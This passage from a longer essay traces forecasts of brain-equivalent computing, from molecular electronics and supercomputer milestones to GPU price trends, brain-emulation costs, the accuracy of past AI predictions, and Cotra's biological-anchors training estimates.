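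Commercial flash memory, which keeps data for years, passed the Caltech circuit's density of 10^11 bits per square centimetre around 2014. The Caltech team thought their design could reach almost 10^12, beyond which, Caltech said, "you begin to run out of molecules". Flash memory passed that density too by 2022, because manufacturers stacked cells in more than 100 layers and stored several bits in each cell, which was not possible with a single layer of molecules.

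### Contacts, yield and titanium

The most serious scientific problem was that, in some molecular switches, the molecules may not have caused the switching. Several groups had used titanium for the top electrode, assuming that it formed only a very thin layer of titanium carbide where it touched the molecules. *Electronic switching in nanoscale titanium oxide devices* reported that devices that had shown "molecular" switching, when peeled apart, contained a few nanometres of titanium oxide instead, and concluded that the oxide was responsible for the switching. An earlier HP paper, *Electronic Conduction and Switching in Metal / Molecule / Metal Structures*, had reported that nearly all the switching took place in one or two channels less than 30 nanometres wide. If the molecules had been responsible, one would expect the whole layer to take part.

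These results do not discredit every molecular switch. The Caltech memory's data faded within an hour, as expected if the rings slid back to their usual positions. But its top wires contained titanium, according to Chemistry World (Scientific American says platinum), so the fading alone does not rule out that oxide contributed to the switching. HP went on to develop titanium oxide switches, and in 2008 presented them as memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

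Even with a stable metal, the contact between metal and molecule can dominate the measurement. Heath and Ratner explained that charge moves between the two when they touch, which can create a barrier that hides the molecule's own behavior. Chemists liked sulfur and gold because they join easily, but that bond may not be the best one for carrying current. Theory could not yet predict how a molecule's energy levels would line up with those of the metal. Heath and Ratner added that nobody had tested any molecular logic or memory device for reliability or for stability at different temperatures.

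AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the HP consortium's yield, the share of devices that work, was still too low for chipmakers. The US defense research agency DARPA was paying for much of this work.

The organisational history is also discouraging for rivals to silicon. Mody's *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials* describes IBM's attempt to build computers from Josephson junctions, which are very fast superconducting switches. By the early 1980s the project had about 125 staff and cost $20 million a year. A 1980 review estimated that after another decade of work these chips might be three to six times as fast as silicon ones. Three years later the expected advantage had shrunk, and IBM cancelled the project. In 1992 the IBM physicist Robert Keyes observed that only relays, vacuum tubes and transistors had ever met the requirements of large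 computers. He included molecular electronics among the proposals that lacked essential features.

Silicon improved steadily, so a new component had to beat the chips that would exist by the time it was ready. In *The long history of molecular electronics* (2009), the historians Mody and Hyungsub Choi were more hopeful about the latest attempts than about earlier ones. They judged that new nanotechnology institutions and partnerships between universities and companies had finally brought some form of molecular electronics close to acceptance by the chip industry.

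Mainstream processors still contained no molecular switches in 2026. Nanowerk's *Computing beyond silicon may depend on circuits built molecule by molecule* (2026) describes a review that lists switches, diodes and transistors among the molecular devices that work reliably in the laboratory. Light changes the conductance of some switches about a hundredfold. The review gives a possible density of 10^14 devices per square centimetre, or one per square nanometre, but existing arrays have reached only 10^9 to 10^12 per square centimetre. Organic molecules break down above about 200 °C, while standard chipmaking steps exceed 400 °C, so manufacturers would have to add the molecules last.

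The review describes two uses as especially promising, sensors and molecular memristors for brain-inspired computing. In one sensor, researchers followed a single enzyme through each cycle of its reaction by measuring the current through it. A memristor's resistance could serve as the weight of a synapse. In 2022 a group made a single molecule, a carbon cage with metal inside, that stored a bit and performed simple logic at room temperature. Neither use requires replacing the transistors in an ordinary processor, which is probably why they look more achievable.

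### Ten billion transistors, then a hundred billion

Silicon chips passed the element counts in the old forecasts without using molecular switches. In 1981 John Mayo of Bell Labs wrote that features tens of nanometres wide might eventually allow more than a billion components on a chip. MIT Technology Review's *The Very Large Impact of the Very Small* (2010) compares his essay with what followed. Chips had about 150,000 components in 1981 and more than two billion in 2010, a doubling every 2.1 years.

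Processors reached ten billion transistors, the number of neurons that McCulloch and von Neumann had assumed, in 2015. A single die, one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, passed the modern count of 86 billion neurons in 2023 and 100 billion transistors in 2024. The manufacturers' figures are:

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Transistors per human neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle SPARC M7 | 2015 | 10 billion | 0.12 |
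| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 0.93 |
| Apple M1 Ultra, two dies | 2022 | 114 billion | 1.3 |
| Apple M3 Max | 2023 | 92 billion | 1.1 |
| Nvidia B200, two dies | 2024 | 208 billion | 2.4 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, a whole wafer | 2024 | 4 trillion | 47 |
| Nvidia Rubin, two main dies | 2026 | 336 billion | 3.9 |

Reed and Tour had expected heat to limit molecular chips to about 10^12 devices. Rubin has a third as many silicon transistors, but it is much larger and uses far more power than the chips they had in mind.

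Better lithography accounts for much of the increase. Chipmakers shine light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. For years they used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They made finer patterns with it by putting water between the lens and the wafer and by printing a single layer in several exposures. In 2019 they began mass production with light of 13.5 nanometres. Factories became expensive, as Reed and Tour had warned, but the two had quoted a projection of nearly $200 billion per factory by 2015, which was far too high. Nanowerk puts the cost of a recent factory at more than $20 billion.

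A lithography machine can expose only about eight square centimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia and Apple get around this by joining two dies so closely that programs can treat them as one processor. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and adds wires between the areas that would normally become separate chips. A wafer always has flaws, so the company includes spare processing units and routes signals around the faulty ones, as the crossbar's designers had planned. Stacking helps memory most, because memory cells produce less heat than logic and can sit in hundreds of layers.

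Joining dies into one processor has kept the trend in transistor counts going. The highest count in the table for one ordinary die doubled only every 2.7 years between 2015 and 2024. With joined dies treated as one processor, the highest count doubled about every 2.2 years between 2015 and 2026.

Silicon also reached the brain's synapse counts, but only in large installations. At one transistor per synapse, matching 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes about 300 to 3,000 Rubin processors, or 25 to 250 Cerebras wafers.

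### The energy of a switch

When a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small amount of capacitance. With typical modern values of about 10^-16 farads and 0.7 volts, the energy is

½ × 10^-16 farads × (0.7 volts)² = 2.5 × 10^-17 joules

This is about 8,500 times the Landauer bound. By von Neumann's figures, a 1950s transistor used 10^-7 joules, about four billion times as much. An ordinary switch needs about 90 times the bound to keep errors from thermal noise down to the rate used earlier for molecular switches, so the energy could fall roughly another hundredfold. The wires between transistors also use energy, often more than the transistors do.

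By this measure, a transistor is already more efficient than a synapse. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that one synaptic transmission uses about 10^-14 joules, 400 times as much as switching a transistor. But a transistor does less than a synapse. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts, so each operation uses 4.4 × 10^-13 joules, as much as about 18,000 transistor switchings or 44 synaptic transmissions. The comparison favors the chip because it assumes the maximum speed Nvidia advertises and excludes the power used by cooling and the rest of the computer.

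### Krauss's ten terawatts

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that thinking computers were a long way off because they would need too much power. He claimed that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of the power that all of humanity used. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, a trillion times less. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency. At three years each, they would take 120 years, until about 2135. Krauss thought it extremely unlikely that engineers could achieve so many doublings without changing how computers work.

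Sandberg worked out what brain estimate this implied. The average computer in use consumed about 25 nanojoules per operation:

10^13 watts ÷ 25 × 10^-9 joules = 4 × 10^20 operations per second

That figure, 4 × 10^20 operations per second, is higher than most published estimates. It is 400 times the median of 10^18 in a collection by AI Impacts and 400,000 times the 10^15 that Carlsmith later thought was probably enough. The average energy per operation included many old machines, and one graphics processor already on sale needed only 0.04 nanojoules. At that efficiency, 10^15 operations per second would take 40 kilowatts. Sandberg also corrected the pace of improvement to a halving of energy per operation every 1.57 years, which shortens Krauss's 120 years to 63.

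At the B200's efficiency, 10^15 operations per second take 440 watts, about 22 times the brain's power. Even the 4 × 10^20 implied by Krauss's claim would take about 180 megawatts, which is within the range of a large data center. Some of this improvement came from less precise arithmetic, and some from processors designed for one kind of calculation. Krauss was partly right that efficiency would depend on changes in how computers work, but the necessary changes were smaller than he expected and came much sooner.

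Sandberg objected more broadly that a machine need not use energy the way a brain does. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour because people must use general-purpose thought. A program that worked directly with high-level ideas might need far less computing than billions of neurons perform. This objection shows that Krauss's argument does not prove AI must use enormous power, but it does not provide an estimate of how much AI would need. Sandberg acknowledged that people can get any energy figure they like by choosing how many operations to assume.

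### Why equal counts settled little

One transistor cannot do the work of a synapse, which includes storing a weight. The fast memory inside a processor normally uses six transistors per bit, so storing an eight-bit weight takes 48. Multiplying the weight by a signal and adding the result takes hundreds more, though one circuit can do this for many weights in turn.

The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of fast memory, which at six transistors per bit uses about 2.1 trillion of its 4 trillion transistors. At one byte per synapse, that memory holds 44 billion weights, enough for about six million neurons with 7,000 synapses each. The wafer has about 47 times as many transistors as the human brain has neurons, but it can store far fewer connections than a mouse's brain, which has about 70 million neurons.

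Connections are also much sparser on a chip, where a typical circuit's output drives only a few others. Chips make up for this by moving data over shared wires, which takes time and energy. Adding transistors does not eliminate the delay or the energy use, and a processor can be left waiting for data.

Most of the transistors in a B200 are inactive at any moment. If all 208 billion switched two billion times a second at 2.5 × 10^-17 joules each, they would use about 10,000 watts, not counting the wires. The whole chip draws a tenth of that, so on average at most about one in ten can switch in each cycle. The brain saves energy in a similar way, and Sandberg estimates that it has enough energy for at most 1% of its neurons to fire at the same time.

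A count of parts also leaves out speed. If one in ten of the B200's transistors switches in each cycle, together they switch about 4 × 10^19 times a second, at least 40,000 times Carlsmith's figure for the brain's synaptic events. A circuit can do the arithmetic for one synapse in a few thousand switchings, then do the same for another.

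## 2002–2026: when machines passed the brain estimates, and what AI could do then

Most brain estimates are in operations per second, so measured speed is a better test of the forecasts than transistor count. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has published a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. It ranks them by how quickly they solve a huge set of linear equations in a test called Linpack. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which are precise to about 16 decimal digits.

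### The fastest supercomputers

The lists give a date for each tenfold step from 10^13 to 10^18 operations per second:

| Speed passed | Brain estimate of that size | Machine | List | AI in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith's low end | Earth Simulator, Japan | June 2002 | A chess program drew a match with the world champion |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | BlueGene/L, US | June 2005 | Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course |
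| 10^15 | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | Roadrunner, US | June 2008 | A go program beat a professional who gave it a nine-stone head start |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | K computer, Japan | November 2011 | IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's and Carlsmith's high ends | Summit, US | June 2018 | Programs could beat the best go players, label photographs and translate text |
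| 10^18 | Spiking network, 2008 | Frontier, US | June 2022 | Language models wrote fluent text and short programs, with frequent mistakes |

The Earth Simulator, a climate computer that cost 60 billion yen, was almost five times as fast as the previous leader (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*). BlueGene/L passed 10^14 floating-point operations per second after its builders doubled its size (TOP500, *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*). Roadrunner passed 10^15 on 26 May 2008 (OSTI, *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*), and the K computer reached 1.05 × 10^16 in 2011 (TOP500, *November 2011*).

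Bostrom's forecasts were accurate by this record. BlueGene/L passed his lower estimate on time, and Summit passed his upper estimate of 10^17 in 2018, within the range of 2015 to 2024 that he had forecast.

Two of the dates could be earlier. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical maximum of 1.25 × 10^17 in 2016, but TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) gives its measured speed as 9.3 × 10^16, just short of 10^17. China also reportedly had two machines faster than 10^18 before Frontier, one of them running for more than a year. Their owners never submitted results, according to insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022).

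The choice of test makes a bigger difference. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) lists Frontier at 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second on Linpack, but 6.86 × 10^18 on a version that does most of its arithmetic with shorter numbers. Japan's Fugaku had already passed 10^18 on that version in 2020. Another test, HPCG, makes processors fetch scattered data from memory, as many scientific programs do. China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the 2026 lists, scores 2.2 × 10^18 on Linpack but only 2.2 × 10^16 on HPCG, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). No listed supercomputer has passed 10^17 on HPCG.

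Progress at the top of the list has slowed. The leading speed doubled about every 14 months from 2002 to 2011 and about every 19 months from 2011 to 2022. The next doubling took four years. In November 2026 the top ten machines were the same as in June, and only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains that most new hardware now goes to AI data centers, which rarely appear on the list.

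Those data centers are much larger. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the two largest together have the computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the larger site must be capable of at least 10^21. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 to match the human brain.

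In *2006*, an essay on the past and future of AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) estimated that the supercomputers of the day had about 1% of a brain's computing power and expected computers to become roughly 1,000 times faster each decade. Whether they did depends heavily on which machines one counts. The leading Linpack score rose only about 8,000-fold in the next 20 years, far short of the million-fold increase he expected. The largest AI data center, however, is at least 3.8 million times as fast as the 2006 leader, if one accepts 16-bit arithmetic and the manufacturer's maximum speed.

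### A thousand dollars of hardware

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast how much computing power $1,000 would buy. Graphics cards, which gamers buy to draw images, have long offered the most raw arithmetic for the money. No list like the TOP500 tracks these cards, so the table uses Nvidia's maximum speeds and list prices. Those prices leave out the rest of the computer, and buyers often had to pay more.

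| Card | Year and price | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017, $699 | 3.5 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^13 | no gain | no gain |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018, $999 | 4.2 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^14 | not supported as FLOPs |
| RTX 3080 | 2020, $699 | 4.7 × 10^11 | 3.0 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^14 | not supported as FLOPs |
| RTX 5080 | 2025, $999 | 8.8 × 10^11 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^14 |

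Chips process shorter numbers faster because the circuits that multiply them are smaller and the numbers take less time to move. Halving the number of digits cuts a multiplier to roughly a quarter of its size, so more multipliers fit on the chip. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well, so Nvidia added special units for arithmetic on short numbers.

A single card costing less than $1,000 passed 10^13 in 2017 with 32-bit numbers. Such a card passed 10^14 in 2018 with 16-bit numbers, but the RTX 5080 was still short of it in 2025 with 32-bit numbers. The choice of precision moves that date by more than seven years. No card in the table has reached even 10^12 in the 64-bit arithmetic that the TOP500 uses.

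Moravec's forecast of 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 in the 2020s holds up. Grace converted his figure to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s with a formula based on real computers, and in 2020 the RTX 3080 graphics card reached almost exactly that speed with 32-bit numbers. A strict reading is less favorable, because Moravec counted the instructions of an ordinary processor. A 16-core processor running at five billion cycles per second, with each core completing four instructions per cycle, executes 3.2 × 10^11 instructions per second, about 300 times too few. The graphics card still seems the fairer choice, because the edge-detecting programs behind his estimate apply the same simple steps to every point of a picture, which is what such cards do best.

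Kurzweil's forecast failed at every numerical precision. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2019, and later revised this to 10^16 by about 2020. At the RTX 3080's price, $1,000 bought 1.7 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2020 even with 16-bit numbers, about one-sixtieth of his later forecast. Starting from the RTX 5080's 16-bit speed, reaching 10^16 would take another 5.4 doublings, or until about 2036 if each takes two years. That may be optimistic, because 32-bit speed per dollar rose by only about a third in the more than four years between the RTX 3080 and the RTX 5080. Most of the advertised improvement came from using shorter numbers.

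Hourly prices allow a more direct comparison with human workers. In 2015 Grace estimated that enough hardware to match Moravec's figure cost about $3 an hour, Kurzweil's 10^16 about $1,000, and a spiking network at 10^18 about $100,000. She expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, so the spiking network would cost $100 an hour in 2027. By 2025 companies were renting out H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. At that price, 10^16 operations per second cost $20 to $30 an hour, and 10^18 cost $2,000 to $3,000. Prices had fallen about 40-fold in ten years, or tenfold every six years. At that slower pace, the spiking network would cost $100 an hour around 2034.

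The 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough now costs less per hour than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

### What AI could do at each mark

Schmidhuber's essay describes AI between the first two marks and the third. He wrote that much of the practical progress of the previous ten years had come from faster hardware, with few if any fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms. Personal computers had become 1,000 times more powerful, which made it practical to recognise speech, translate text and interpret images with simple statistical methods that needed a lot of computation. The resulting programs were useful, but each could do only its own task.

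By Moravec's estimate, a supercomputer used for physics had already matched the brain in 2005. MoGo, the go program in the table, ran in 2008 on 800 processor cores with a combined speed of about 1.5 × 10^13 operations per second. Watson is a closer test of Moravec's figure because it could perform about 8 × 10^13 operations per second, nearly as many as he estimated for the brain. It received the quiz clues as text because it could not see or hear, and it could do little besides answer questions.

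The change that led to present AI systems came in 2012, four years after Roadrunner passed 10^15. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network to name the main object in a photograph. Allowed five guesses per picture, it was wrong 15% of the time, against 26% for the next best entry in that year's ImageNet competition. They trained it on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each and together could perform about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, which is below the lowest mark in the table.

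OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after Frontier passed 10^18, and language models became widely useful around then. The timing was a coincidence, because OpenAI did not train or run its models on Frontier. The record-setting machine did not itself produce a leap in AI on any of the six dates.

### Why the marks passed quietly

Perhaps the estimates were too low. If matching a brain takes 10^18 operations per second, no listed supercomputer could have done it before 2022, and that alone would explain the quiet years from 2005 to 2018. This remains possible for the brain as a whole, because nobody can check how much computing it takes to do everything a person can until someone builds a machine that does it.

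Slow hardware cannot explain the delay in object recognition, though. The Toronto network needs about 1.4 × 10^9 operations per picture, or 1.4 × 10^10 operations per second at ten pictures per second, the rate Moravec assumed for the eye. A good desktop computer running at its maximum speed could do that in 2006, six years before the network existed.

The cost of the machines explains more. Roadrunner, which belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, cost $100 million (Ferguson 2008, *No Surprise*). Moravec had predicted that nobody would use such a machine to imitate a person. Yet the 2012 result needed little computing. The two cards ran for about six days, performing at most 1.6 × 10^18 operations. Roadrunner could have done that many in under half an hour, and in 2002 the Earth Simulator could have done them in 13 hours.

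Someone could therefore afford a single run, but finding the right program took many. If the Earth Simulator lasted five years, 13 hours of its time was worth about $140,000. The researchers owned the two cards, which cost $1,000 and could repeat the experiment 60 times a year. This fits Moravec's argument that slow computers had held AI back by limiting trial and error. On that view, AI progress depends more on the speed of a machine that a graduate student can leave running for a week than on the speed of the world's fastest machine.

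Researchers also lacked some methods, but several important ones already existed. The Toronto network used a design and training procedure from the 1980s. Its creators added several improvements and trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that did not exist when the Earth Simulator was new. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had helped invent long short-term memory, a network for processing sequences. In his 2006 essay, he rated it the most powerful of its kind for many applications, and Google built its translation service on a large version in 2016. He thought the most important recent development was a mathematical theory of optimal problem-solvers, most of them far too slow to run, but this theory played no direct part in the systems that succeeded. The transformer, the design behind current language models, did require a new idea, which Google researchers published in 2017.

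Finally, a machine has to be trained as well as run, and training takes far more computing. A computer that only matches a brain's speed would need as many years as a child to learn from the same experience.

These explanations fit together. Before about 2010, the people who had fast machines were not trying to build AI, and the people who were trying could not run enough experiments to find out which of their methods worked. The estimates may also be too low, but the quiet years are not strong evidence of that. They are better evidence against the idea that intelligence appears almost automatically once hardware is fast enough. Grace reasoned in 2015 that if computers had passed the level of the brain uneventfully, one could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important and begin to doubt that it was even fairly important.

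### What brain simulations show

Simulating a brain avoids having to invent a program for intelligence, because the program is a copy of the brain. The most thorough recent review, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes.

For a mouse, they estimate that each neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether the program treats it as a single point or divides it into five compartments. They put the whole mouse at about 10^14 FLOP/s. Applying the same figures per neuron to other animals gives a rough comparison, though a worm's neurons work quite differently from a mouse's:

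| Animal | Neurons | FLOP/s | Memory | Wiring mapped by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 10^8 to 10^9 | 5 to 9 megabytes | all, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 4 × 10^10 to 6 × 10^11 | 2 to 4 gigabytes | all |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 | 1 to 2 terabytes | 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes | about a millionth of the brain |

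By these figures, hardware has rarely been the obstacle to simulating a brain. A Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 could have simulated the worm's nervous system, a year before biologists published its wiring. Supercomputers passed 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for the fly, in 1997, but the first complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain appeared in 2024. For humans, supercomputers passed the low end of the range in 2013 and the high end in 2020, but a complete wiring map is still far off.

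According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of mammal brains are now limited mainly by memory and by the connections between processors, rather than by arithmetic. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processors is more than fast enough to simulate a mouse brain, but its 288 gigabytes of memory hold at most about a quarter of the data. Simulating a human brain would require the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of these processors, although 150 could do the arithmetic if they ran at full speed.

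The processors would not run at full speed when simulating a brain, because their arithmetic units would spend most of their time waiting for data. Each processor can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. AI programs multiply large blocks of numbers, which uses each byte many times. A brain simulation must fetch a synapse's weight when a spike arrives, do a few operations with it, and then fetch another weight from elsewhere in memory. The spikes also have to travel between thousands of processors within about a thousandth of a second to keep pace with a real brain.

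Actual simulations show how much computing power this takes. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion simplified neurons, 2% of a human brain, and one second of activity took 40 minutes. If the work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a whole brain in real time would have needed about 120,000 K computers, or 10^21 FLOP/s. That is thousands of times the range in the table, even though the simulated neurons were no more detailed than those the table's estimates assume. In 2025 a team including researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle ran a much more detailed model of nearly ten million mouse neurons on Fugaku, but it was still about 32 times slower than real time.

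The largest brain simulations reach their size by simplifying the brain. In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, which is perhaps a tenth of the real number. Nobody knows the brain's true wiring either. Zanichelli and colleagues treat human-scale simulations as tests of feasibility.

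Mapping a mammal's wiring is mostly a problem of time and money. By the review's figures, twenty of the best electron microscopes, running without interruption, would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, so it would take 48,000 microscopes to scan in the same time. The human images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain nearly $9 trillion, and mammal neurons are harder to trace. Researchers have scanned a cubic millimetre of human brain but have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

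A complete map would still not be enough. It shows which cells connect, but usually not how strongly, or which chemicals they use. Recordings of living brains could supply some of this, but the largest share of neurons anyone has recorded at once is about 80% in young zebrafish, 50% in the worm and 1% in the mouse. Most models also leave out the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave.

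Simulations of small animals have improved since Carlsmith wrote in 2020. Models of the worm with simulated bodies now reproduce particular behaviors, and models of the fly's whole brain correctly predict which neurons respond during feeding and grooming. These results suggest that wiring alone explains a good deal. But no one has yet simulated a complete worm, 39 years after biologists mapped its wiring. The reviewers estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

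### How past AI predictions have fared

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked whether people who predict AI tend to be right. They analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

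Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, as Grace pointed out in 2016 and they agreed. Their data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because people who expect AI in 100 years have less reason to announce it.

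AI Impacts, the group Grace led, cleaned up the same collection and looked for this effect. The median date from people who made public statements was less than a decade earlier than the median from similar people who answered surveys. Researchers working on general AI were more optimistic than other AI researchers. As a group, the six predictions made before 1980 probably put AI too early. Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years ahead.

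In 2016, Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, examined the history of AI forecasts. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers had exaggerated even that peak. He also found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

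This last finding matters most for hardware-based forecasts. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all belong to the 1990s circle, so their agreement on the early twenty-first century is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. None of the studies measured the accuracy of hardware-based forecasts separately, and there are too few such forecasts to do it well. Of the dates for AI in this tradition, Good's 1978 and Moravec's 1986 have clearly failed. Both forecasts were made before 1980, when forecasters in general predicted AI too early. Most of the other dates fall in the 2020s or later.

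## 2020–2026: from running a brain to training a machine

The earlier forecasts gave dates for a machine fast enough to run a program that could match a brain, but did not say where the program would come from. By 2020 the best AI programs came from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a neural network until it performs well. Training takes far more computing than running the finished network. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how many operations it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI) and when somebody could afford them. TAI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

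She used the year when the computing becomes affordable as a stand-in for the year when transformative AI arrives. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that this gave her something concrete to calculate a median for. She saw reasons why the real date might be earlier or later.

### A lifetime of computing

Cotra's simplest estimate treats growing up as a training run. Carlsmith had concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match a brain, and a person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

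10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A computer does not have to spend 32 years on this. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed of the Frontier supercomputer, it takes 12 days.

Cotra doubted that 10^24 FLOP would be enough, because AI systems learn much less from each example than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had processed about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. A baby also starts with a brain that evolution may have prepared for recognising faces and learning languages. She raised the figure a thousandfold to 10^27, and admitted that the size of the increase was somewhat arbitrary.

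She then gave less weight to the lowest figures, which moved the median to 10^28. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. She reasoned that if a run of that size or a little larger could transform the economy, some company would already have paid for one.

Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP, one lifetime's worth of computing, in 2022. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25, or 20 lifetimes. Neither model had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of the time. That agrees with Cotra's view, and her adjusted figure was 500 times GPT-4's total.

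Data centers have only recently become large enough to reach the adjusted figure. A training run using a third of the largest site's 10^21 operations a second would take five weeks to reach 10^27 FLOP and almost a year to reach 10^28.

### How long is one example?

Cotra gave most of her weight to estimates that start from the speed of the finished system. She put this at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the figure for the brain, to allow for engineers designing less efficiently than evolution. The training compute is then

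speed × length of one example × number of examples

Time here is measured in "subjective" seconds. One subjective second is the time the system takes to process what a person takes in during one second, so running the system on a faster computer does not change the total.

The number of examples needed depends on how many parameters, or adjustable values, the network learns. Based on existing networks, Cotra expected a system of this speed to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly comparable to the number of synapses in the brain. She expected that doubling the parameters would multiply the examples needed by about 1.7. Her central values give around 10^14 examples.

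The length of an example, which she called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. When a network predicts the next word, the answer comes at once. When it manages a long project, the answer may take months. Cotra thought anything from a second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. For the medium horizon, 8.8 hours is about 32,000 seconds:

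10^16 FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10^4 seconds × 10^14 examples ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

The system would need about 100 billion years of experience. Nobody could collect that much from real life, so most of it would have to come from simulations or from breaking long tasks into short ones.

Training compute is harder to estimate for a system that needs skills of many lengths. Suppose that some fraction of the training examples teaches the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder teaches the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. According to Cotra, the average example lasts 4.4 years if the fraction is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. The system with the 80% fraction would need about 150,000 times less training compute than the one with 20%, although both must learn skills of the same lengths.

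Cotra thought that networks trained on short examples could probably automate more than 5% of paid work, or make it much more efficient, in areas such as customer service, routine programming and research assistance. But she considered it possible that transformative AI would need abilities that evolution had shaped over whole lifetimes, such as learning a new skill quickly. If engineers could train these only by letting a system practise for subjective months or years, the long horizon would apply.

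### Six anchors

She called her estimates biological anchors because each of them starts from some quantity in biology. The figures below are her medians for training with the methods of 2020, and each weight is the probability she gave to that anchor being the right guide:

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
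| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | brain speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, examples of weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
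| None of these | more than any anchor predicts | no figure | 10% |

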